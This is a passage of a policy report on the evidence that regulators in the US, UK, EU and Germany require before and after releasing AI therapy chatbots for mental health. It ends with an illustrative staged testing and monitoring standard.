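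The FDA then asked about selling the chatbot over the counter. For people already diagnosed with depression, the committee would consider this only in mild cases. It wanted evidence that the chatbot worked as well without supervision as with it, a reliable way to confirm the diagnosis, and long-term safety data. Members saw considerably more risk in a chatbot that made the diagnosis itself, because it would have to rule out physical illness and recognise suicidal patients. They were most worried about a chatbot that diagnosed and treated several conditions.

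According to the FDA, the committee wanted high-quality trials by independent investigators over a substantial period for over-the-counter use. The evidence on Ash and Kai doesn't meet that standard because people who worked for the companies helped write both studies.

Members wanted much stricter standards for patients aged 21 and under. They called for large trials involving specialists in young people's mental health, different designs for different ages, and limits on screen time. They were strongly uncomfortable with young people using such a device without a clinician. Many young Americans already ask chatbots for mental health advice, nearly always without these safeguards.

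The committee wanted makers to monitor chatbots already on sale for declining performance, overuse and a gradual shift from their approved purpose. It also wanted patients and clinicians to have a clear way to report adverse events, and prescribers to be able to see how their patients use the product.

The committee's advice does not bind the FDA, and it does not specify how many people a trial should include, how long it should last or what rate of harm would be acceptable. A company could test its chatbot on 100 people or on 10,000 and claim to have followed the advice, although the smaller trial would be much less able to rule out rare harms.

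### Approving changes in advance

A device maker normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety. This would be a constant burden for a company that updates its model every few weeks, so the FDA lets the company submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application.

The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one and what result counts as a pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. For example, a company might get permission to retrain its suicide-risk detector as long as the new version misses no more cases than the old one in a test the FDA has agreed to. For products that use generative AI, the FDA would look at how precisely the plan describes each change, what limits it sets on automatic updates, and how the company will track performance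 and tell users about changes.

A plan like this works well for the detector, because the test measures what the detector is supposed to do. Replacing the whole language model is much harder to cover, because every reply could change and the company would need a quick test of whether the new model harms more people than the old one. Simulated patients are the obvious candidate for this test, but nobody has shown that a chatbot's score with them predicts harm to real users.

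### The FDA's position in late 2026

The FDA has not authorised any generative AI device for mental health. At the November 2025 meeting, Michelle Tarver, the director of its devices centre, said that none of the more than 1,200 authorised AI devices was one. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker on a wellness app's website, reports that the list had grown to 1,614 by September 2026 and still contained none. GAO's account in November is consistent with this. Moen also dates the clearance of Motivista, the schizophrenia app, to 30 July, which suggests that the news only came out in October.

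The FDA has not told developers what evidence it would accept, either. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a document on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments, but lists it as "under construction", below two higher-priority lists. Moen found in September that the FDA had published nothing specific to digital mental health and that its main guidance on AI devices was still a draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027 include AI.

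The main step since the committee met has been the FDA's request for public views in August 2026. It took the form of a discussion paper with 26 questions about medical devices that use generative AI, according to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper is not guidance and does not set out what evidence companies should submit. By the October deadline, patients, clinicians and companies had sent in hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

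Two ideas in the paper would matter a great deal for therapy chatbots. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the FDA as considering competence tests inspired by how clinicians earn their credentials. This would be a doubtful model for therapy, since therapists get their licences without showing how their patients fare. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. This makes sense only if the monitoring can detect the harms that the FDA did not check for before release.

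### Treating patients while collecting evidence

The FDA is already testing a version of this trade in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets selected companies supply patients in ACCESS with devices the agency has not authorised. ACCESS is run by Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for older people, and covers conditions including depression and anxiety. The FDA plans to choose up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas.

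To be eligible, a device must not pose a potential for serious risk, and patients must use it alongside outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions* lists what the agency may ask companies for:

- data showing that the device is adequately safe and could reasonably be expected to help
- a plan for limiting risks and monitoring how patients do
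- performance goals and a plan for analysing patients' outcomes
- interim reports, for instance every six months, covering adverse events and new risks
- a date by which the company will apply for ordinary authorisation.

The list does not include a comparison group, so the results could mislead, as the uncontrolled studies of debriefing did. The FDA also must judge that a device poses no serious risk before the pilot has collected any data on it.

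By late August 2026 the FDA had chosen four companies for its digital device pilot, two of them in mental health. SonderMind is developing a smartphone app for adults aged 22 and over with moderate depression or anxiety to use alongside therapy or medication, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. Limbic's product, Unpacked, is much closer to a therapy chatbot. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that an AI voice agent phones Medicare patients for scheduled 20-minute sessions of CBT, overseen by clinicians. MedTech Dive describes Limbic as based in London, but the pilot is open only to US-based manufacturers, so Limbic presumably takes part through an American company.

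FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the chosen devices work for the uses in the pilot. Companies can ask the FDA to waive the usual research rules on informed consent and ethics review. According to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, patients still get some protection because the organisations treating them must obtain enhanced consent and tell them the device is part of the pilot.

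If TEMPO's reports are thorough, they could provide some of the first systematic data on AI therapy in ordinary care. But they will cover supervised patients and provide little information about people who download a chatbot without telling anyone.

### What the states ask for

State legislatures have acted faster than the FDA, but few of their laws require evidence about patients. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists the states that had banned these chatbots by November 2026: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

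The bans differ in scope. Illinois's law of August 2025 forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The law makes no exception for chatbots that have done well in trials. Nevada's law bars AI suppliers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care.

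Like the FDA's test, these two laws depend heavily on what a company offers. They could remove a purpose-built system that has some evidence behind it while leaving people free to confide in a general-purpose chatbot that has none. A ban can still be reasonable while the evidence is so thin, but it may change which chatbot people use more than whether they use one.

Utah's 2025 law, HB 452, covers generative chatbots that a supplier presents, or a reasonable person would see, as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. Suppliers must tell users that they are talking to AI. Suppliers can also earn a defence against some legal claims by filing a written safety policy with the state, following it, and keeping records of how they developed the chatbot, including its underlying model and training data.

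The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in development and how the supplier tests the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards. The testing is meant to ensure that the chatbot's output poses no greater risk to users than therapy with a licensed professional would.

Taken literally, this standard is very demanding, because a supplier would need to know how often therapists' patients come to harm and how often its own users do. But the law does not specify a method, a number of participants or a comparison group, so a supplier might rely on clinicians reading a few hundred test conversations. The defence is also optional. Its main value as evidence is that a court could later examine what the supplier had tested and when.

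California's SB 243, also from 2025, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT probably fit this definition. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals their chatbots made.

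That count will be hard to interpret. If a company reports 40,000 referrals one year and 80,000 the next, its users may have become more distressed, its detector may have improved, or it may have twice as many users. The law does not require the company to report how many people used the chatbot, how many of them contacted the crisis service or what happened to them. The reports could show that a company has a working procedure, but not that the procedure prevents deaths.

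Other authorities can demand evidence once they suspect a problem. Steptoe reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered seven companies whose chatbots act as companions to provide information. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, alleging that its characters had posed as licensed psychiatrists. About a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other mental health harms are proceeding together in San Francisco. Lawsuits can reveal internal records, but they begin after somebody has been hurt, and courts decide what happened to particular people without estimating how often such harm occurs.

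### The United Kingdom

In Britain, whether a digital mental health product counts as a medical device also depends on its intended purpose. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance in 2025 that bases this decision on whether the product has a medical purpose and how sophisticated its software is. A chatbot that adapts treatment to a patient's symptoms would probably count, but a digital leaflet about depression would not.

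Manufacturers need clinical evidence in proportion to their device's risk. They can declare their own compliance for devices in the lowest risk class, but an outside body must check the evidence for those in higher classes. Since June 2025, stricter rules have also required manufacturers to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents.

Slingshot AI withdrew Ash from the UK in January 2026. The withdrawal alone does not show that Ash had harmed anyone there or that the MHRA had ruled it a medical device.

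The MHRA is still working out how to test such products. It announced in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) that it had opened a regulatory sandbox in November 2026, where developers and regulators try out assessment methods together. The agency runs it with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which treatments to use. The programme will examine evidence requirements and patient safety, according to Business Quarter's *MHRA opens mental health AI testing programme* (2026).

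### The European Union and Germany

The EU has separate laws for medical devices and for AI. The medical device law requires the maker of a therapy chatbot with a medical purpose to carry out a clinical evaluation, which may draw on studies of an equivalent device. The maker must then keep collecting data and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. It must also report any statistically significant increase in less serious incidents that could change the balance of benefit and risk. Few other rules come so close to requiring companies to look for a safety signal, but this one applies only to products that count as medical devices.

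The AI Act covers far more chatbots but has different requirements. Since August 2026, companies have had to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply to AI devices that need outside review, but they will. These rules cover areas such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, and do not require companies to show that patients get better.

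Germany has the clearest arrangement for letting patients use a product while its maker collects evidence. Doctors can prescribe apps from an official directory, and the state health insurance system pays for them. An app must already comply with EU device law. A maker that cannot yet prove a benefit can apply for a provisional listing by submitting early data that make a benefit plausible and an independent institution's plan for a comparative study. The maker usually has 12 months to produce the results, and the authorities can extend this to 24. If the study fails to show a benefit, the app loses its place in the directory.

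This is stricter than TEMPO in one important way, because the company must compare users with people who do not have the app. But the study is mainly meant to show a benefit, and a study large enough to do that can still miss a rare harm.

### Which rules require outcome data

Rules that require data on patients' outcomes apply almost entirely to products that companies present as treatment. Rules that cover general-purpose chatbots mostly require notices and crisis procedures.

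| Rule | Data on patients' outcomes | Disclosure or crisis procedures | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation | Yes, usually from a randomised trial | Labelling and adverse event reports | Only if intended as treatment |
| TEMPO | Yes, but companies collect them during use | Enhanced consent and interim reports | No |
| FDA wellness policy | No | No | Exempt if they make only wellness claims |
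| Illinois's ban | No, and a good trial earns no exemption | No | Only if offered as therapy |
| Utah's HB 452 | No, though the defence requires records of testing | Yes | Only if people would reasonably see them as therapy |
| California's SB 243 | No, only counts of crisis referrals | Yes | Probably |
| UK device law | Clinical evidence in proportion to risk | Incident reports | Only with a medical purpose |
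| EU device law | Clinical evidence in proportion to risk | Incident and trend reports | Only with a medical purpose |
| EU AI Act | No | Users must know they are talking to AI | Yes |
| German provisional listing | Yes, from a comparative study after listing | Through EU device law | No |

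## How much evidence should be required before release?

Current rules rarely specify how many people should try a therapy chatbot before its general release, or what rate of harm would be too high. Consumer advocates want trials like those for new drugs, while some advisers to developers prefer an earlier release with close monitoring. Chatbot companies point out that people go without care while a release is delayed. Others would assess a chatbot much as examiners assess a clinician.

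### Two randomised trials

Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, takes the strictest position. Its health researchers urged the FDA to require at least two well-designed randomised trials, which might compare a chatbot with a licensed therapist or with medication, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots* (2026). Abrams presented the group's case in November 2025, in *Testimony to FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee*, but did not say how many trials the FDA should require. Abrams asked for sufficiently large randomised studies with robust comparison groups, and for the FDA to put these chatbots in its highest-risk class by default. Abrams also said that children should not use them for serious mental illness until adults have done so safely.

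The best reason for a second trial is that the first may mislead. At the usual 5% significance level, a useless chatbot has about a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial in one trial, but only about one chance in 1,600 of doing so in two independent trials. Abrams cited a computer game for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder as an example of what weak requirements can let through. The FDA has authorised the game, although Abrams thinks it does little, if anything, for most symptoms.

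Two trials of ordinary size would still miss rare harms. If 300 people used the chatbot in each trial and none suffered a particular harm, the rule of three would give an upper 95% confidence limit of 0.5% for the rate of that harm, or 5,000 people in a million. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 would have about a 6% chance of occurring at least once among the 600.

Trials also take time. Zuckerman (2025), in *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee*, doubted that researchers could measure meaningful outcomes for a product that changes from week to week. She still wanted randomised trials, and she warned that many trials of new devices have no control group. A developer could solve part of the problem by freezing one version until its trial ends. That seems a reasonable condition for allowing the developer to claim that the product treats depression.

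### Early release with monitoring

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues for gathering much of the evidence after release. A trial before release covers one version and one group of people, and can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Monitoring covers the product's actual users, including those on later versions, and can reveal failures nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices through the FDA, so its clients would save money from this approach, but its point about versions is sound.

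Monitoring has to track what happens to people, but the three methods Crowell & Moring list from the FDA's discussion paper mainly examine what the chatbot writes. These methods are repeating the tests done before release, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for declining performance.

Relying on reports of harm is no better. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000, about 30 of its first 30,000 users will be seriously harmed. If people report only 6% of cases, as is typical for drug reactions, the company will hear of about two and could easily attribute them to coincidence. Zuckerman also asked how much monitoring the FDA could realistically do, since it was short of staff even before recent cuts.

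A company that releases early also needs a limit on the number of users. Without one, it could sign up a million people before its first safety report is due. If it is allowed to add users only after showing how earlier users fared, it has a strong reason to collect that evidence quickly.

### The cost of waiting

Delaying release can also hurt people. FDA (2025) opened its questions to the advisory committee by describing a mental health crisis and a shortage of providers, and suggested that new devices might help. In one set of slides, Megan Coder of the Society for Digital Mental Health cites an OECD report to say that 60% of people who need mental health care cannot get it, and Caitlin Stamatis, head of research at Slingshot AI, says that for many consumers the alternative to a purpose-built product is "ChatGPT – or nothing". Zuckerman told the committee that a shortage of therapy does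 not mean "that anything is better than nothing".

Whether waiting does more harm than good depends on how likely the chatbot is to help. Imagine that 100,000 people a year would use one and have no other source of help. There is a 70% chance that it would stop 4,000 of them from getting worse, and a 30% chance that it would make an extra 4,000 worse. Releasing it now would prevent an average of

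$$0.7 \times 4{,}000 - 0.3 \times 4{,}000 = 1{,}600$$

cases of deterioration a year. If the company first spent a year on a trial that gave the right answer, and released the chatbot only if it helped, it would prevent none in the first year but an average of 2,800 a year after that. Waiting would be better if people were going to use the chatbot for more than about two years and four months, and nobody would discover the harm without a trial.

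If the chance of benefit were 95% instead of 70%, it would take 19 years for the benefits of the delay to make up for its harms. The access argument is therefore strong for a chatbot with good evidence of benefit and weak for one with none.

The argument also depends on what people would do without the chatbot. After Slingshot AI withdrew Ash from the UK, 27% of the users it surveyed turned to general-purpose AI and 26% went without support, according to Coder. This suggests that some users had no better option. But the survey was the company's own, the slides do not account for the other 47%, and the figures do not show whether anyone got worse. In a trial, researchers could observe what people in the comparison group do without the chatbot.

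### The same standard as a therapist

Newly qualified therapists don't have to be tested in a randomised trial, so it may seem unfair to require one for a chatbot. The closest official idea to assessing chatbots as we assess clinicians is the competence testing that the FDA is considering, which Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) likens to the evaluation of doctors. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper draws on a proposal for licensing AI by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel. Examiners can't test a trainee doctor in every situation either, so they test a range of skills and then supervise the trainee's practice. When a question has no single right answer, the FDA might compare the device's reply with that of a panel of experts or "a median clinician in practice".

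After such an exam, a company could confirm a device's performance in five ways:

- running it on past patients' messages
- recording its replies to current patients without showing them to anyone involved in the care
- having actors play patients
- asking clinicians to judge how it handled real cases
- studying patients who use it, possibly in a randomised trial.

The FDA suggests that not every device would need the last of these. A therapy chatbot should have it, because the other methods mainly assess replies that no patient sees, and those replies cannot make a patient better or worse.

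In a comment to the FDA, researchers at Stanford and two other universities warn that no existing benchmark is complex enough to certify a model as a therapist (Stanford HAI, 2025). The American Medical Association (AMA) objects to licensing AI at all, and answers the title question of *Who can be licensed as a physician?* with "Not AI".

Treating chatbots and therapists equally would also ignore scale, since a bad therapist harms only their own patients, while a chatbot can repeat the same mistake with a million people. Requiring equal results would be fairer, but that standard is hard to meet. If 5% of therapists' patients get worse, and a company wants to show that its chatbot's rate is below 7%, it needs about 1,900 people in each group, even if the true rates are identical. Each group would be nearly four times the size of the whole Kai trial.

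### What professional bodies and researchers propose

In April 2026 the AMA asked Congress to bar chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions unless the FDA reviews them. Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that it also wants developers to build in crisis detection, monitor safety after release and report serious incidents. Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, calls for "ongoing oversight, not one-time approval" and stricter testing of tools that minors use in *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait*. The AMA partly accepts the argument that chatbots could improve access to care, and MedCity News' *AMA Calls on Congress to Improve Safeguards for AI Mental Health Chatbots* quotes its view that well-designed tools could ease staff shortages while complementing clinicians.

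*Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices* (Craven, 2025) describes what two other professional bodies told the FDA's advisers. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association was most concerned about products that companies market for one purpose and people use for another. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that current generative models deliver mental health care effectively. She wanted developers to take more of the responsibility that now falls on doctors.

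| | Before release | After release | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association | FDA review of chatbots that diagnose or treat | Safety monitoring and reports of serious incidents | Tell users whether a clinician oversees the chatbot |
| American Psychological Association | Stronger evidence requirements | Stronger monitoring requirements | Public list of cleared products and those the FDA chooses not to regulate |
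| American Psychiatric Association | Larger controlled studies | FDA guidance on surveillance | Standard labels covering validation, training data and limitations |
| Stanford group | Benchmarks developed with clinicians and an independent evaluator | Reports on performance and safety procedures | Researchers' access to the version people use |

All four want evidence before release, some kind of check afterwards and more openness from companies. None of these statements sets a number of participants or an acceptable rate of harm, so Public Citizen's demand for two trials is the most specific. Doctors and psychologists may lose patients to chatbots, which is a reason to examine their arguments carefully but not to dismiss them.

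The Stanford group argues that evaluators need access to the version of a chatbot that the public uses. Researchers usually test a model through an interface meant for programmers. People who open the app may get a different version, with a memory of past conversations, a choice of personalities and frequent updates. Passing a safety test could therefore be weak evidence that the product people use is safe. The group suggests an independent evaluator like the US standards agency NIST, which tests facial recognition systems that companies submit.

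Better benchmarks would improve the first stage of testing, but they cannot support claims about what happens to patients, as Stanford HAI acknowledges. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a later brief by some of the same researchers, draws on tens of thousands of tests and the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. It says chatbots should make clear that they are not sentient and should not form romantic or platonic relationships with users.

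### Do strict rules push people towards untested chatbots?

Someone who loses access to a purpose-built chatbot can immediately switch to ChatGPT. Coder argues in slides that companies building mental health products pay for clinical testing and may have to leave a market when the rules are unclear, while general-purpose chatbots stay freely available. In the same slides, Derrick Hull of Slingshot AI complains that "regulatory pressure is being applied in the wrong places". The FDA's advisory committee did concentrate on products intended as treatment. According to the FDA, the committee's chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools.

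Hull's employer would benefit from lighter rules, but the problem is real. How much harm it does depends on whether purpose-built chatbots are safer than general ones. If fine-tuned models have no meaningful advantage, as Torous and his colleagues found, people who switch to general models lose little. They could lose a lot if the product they gave up had done well in a good trial. This is a reason to make tested products easy to get, but it does not justify exempting purpose-built chatbots from testing.

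In a letter quoted in *AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care*, the AMA argues that both kinds should be regulated by what they do, with regulatory status "based on the function of the technology". The FDA is considering something similar for devices. It might judge risk over a whole realistic conversation, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a chatbot's advice count as less directive. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices. The law firm says formal guidance could be months or years away.

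Lawmakers could also base a company's duties on how people use its chatbot, regardless of how the company advertises it. For example, once 100,000 people a month were using a chatbot for mental health support, its maker would have to commission independent safety tests, publish the results and follow up a sample of users. The threshold should be a number of people rather than a share of users. If 0.1% of a chatbot's billion users sought this kind of help, a 1% threshold would exempt the company even though that is a million people.

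A company could try to avoid such a duty by not finding out how people use its product, so regulators would need independent surveys or audits. The duty would also come too late for the first users, but it could apply before the next major version is released, when the company already knows that many people will confide in the product.

The Stanford group would require companies to designate a separate therapy version of a general-purpose chatbot, with stricter safety requirements. This would give evaluators a specific product to test. But someone who asks for help with an essay and mentions suicide an hour later would probably still be using the ordinary version, so that version needs good crisis safeguards too. The group assumes that people will keep using general-purpose chatbots for support regardless of the rules, and aims to reduce the harm.

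Rewards could also encourage testing. Wright linked the lack of suitable regulation to insurance often not paying for digital treatments. If insurers covered chatbots that had passed a trial, and a public list named them, a company would gain customers by testing its product instead of just avoiding the word "treatment".

### An illustrative staged standard

The standard below is an illustration, and no one has adopted it. It applies to chatbots that companies offer adults as a treatment for depression or anxiety. The upper limits assume that a particular harm never occurred and that researchers would have noticed if it had.

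| Stage | People using the chatbot | Upper limit on an unseen harm | Possible cases in a million users | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tests | None | None | Unknown | Clinicians confirm a dangerous reply |
| Supervised use | 100 | 3% | 30,000 | Ten or more people get clearly worse |
| Randomised trial | 1,000, plus 1,000 without it | 0.3% | 3,000 | Significantly more people get worse with the chatbot |
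| Monitored release | 30,000, plus 30,000 on a waiting list | 0.01% | 100 | Serious events reach a threshold set in advance |

An independent tester would run the simulated tests, using scenarios the developer had not seen. If clinicians confirmed that a reply was dangerous, at this stage or any later one, the process would stop until the developer had fixed the fault.

With 100 supervised users, staff could read everything the chatbot wrote, as they did in the Therabot trial. If the true rate of deterioration were 5%, a rule to stop the chatbot when ten or more users got worse would raise a false alarm only about 3% of the time. If the true rate were 12%, the rule would stop the chatbot about 77% of the time, and the next stage would have to detect the high rate in the remaining cases.

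A trial with 1,000 people in each group could usually detect a rise in the deterioration rate from 5% to about 8%. An independent team would run it, ask both groups the same questions about harm and follow them for at least six months. An independent board would check the results as they came in, using thresholds adjusted for repeated checks.

The monitored release would be open only to the kinds of people who had taken part in the trial. If the trial had excluded people with bipolar disorder, the company could not yet offer them the chatbot. Half of the 60,000 people who signed up would get access at once, and the others would wait six months. Staff could no longer read every message, because 30,000 people who wrote as much as Therabot's users did would send nearly eight million. They would read a random sample instead, and use health records to follow both groups.

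The 0.01% limit would apply to harms that are almost unknown without the chatbot, or that reviewers can confidently trace to it. Suicide attempts would occur in both groups. If one person in 1,000 made an attempt during the six months, researchers could usually detect a near doubling of that risk but would probably miss a 50% increase. They would also have to keep track of nearly everyone, since losing touch with 300 people could hide a rate of harm 100 times the limit.

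Whether 0.01% is low enough depends on the harm. A hundred deaths per million users would be far too many for an app that slightly relieves mild anxiety, while a hundred cases of a few weeks' poor sleep might be acceptable. The company would keep monitoring as it added users, because a harm that affects one person in 50,000 would have less than an even chance of occurring among the first 30,000.

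Small companies may object that they cannot afford this, since the trial alone would be twice the size of Kai's. A public funder could reduce the cost by testing several chatbots against one comparison group. Testing five chatbots this way would take 6,000 participants instead of 10,000, and the results would also give some idea of how much chatbots differ.

The amount of retesting after an update would depend on what had changed:

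| Change | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| New crisis line number | Check that it works |
| New hidden instructions or safety filter | Repeat the simulated tests, then release the change to a random tenth of users |
| Further training on new dialogues or users' ratings | Go back to 100 supervised users |
| New underlying language model | Go back to 100 supervised users, then compare the old and new versions with 1,000 users each |
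| New group of users, such as teenagers, or no more staff monitoring | Repeat the supervised stage and the trial |

If a company found a dangerous fault, it would have to fix it or switch the chatbot off immediately, and could do the full tests afterwards.

Many chatbots run on a model that belongs to another company, which may change it without warning. Covington reports that the FDA has asked whether contracts and technical controls could address this. Innolitics has proposed repeating the same test every night to detect such changes, but by the time a test failed, people would already be using the new model. A contract that keeps the old model available until the new one has passed its tests would protect users better.
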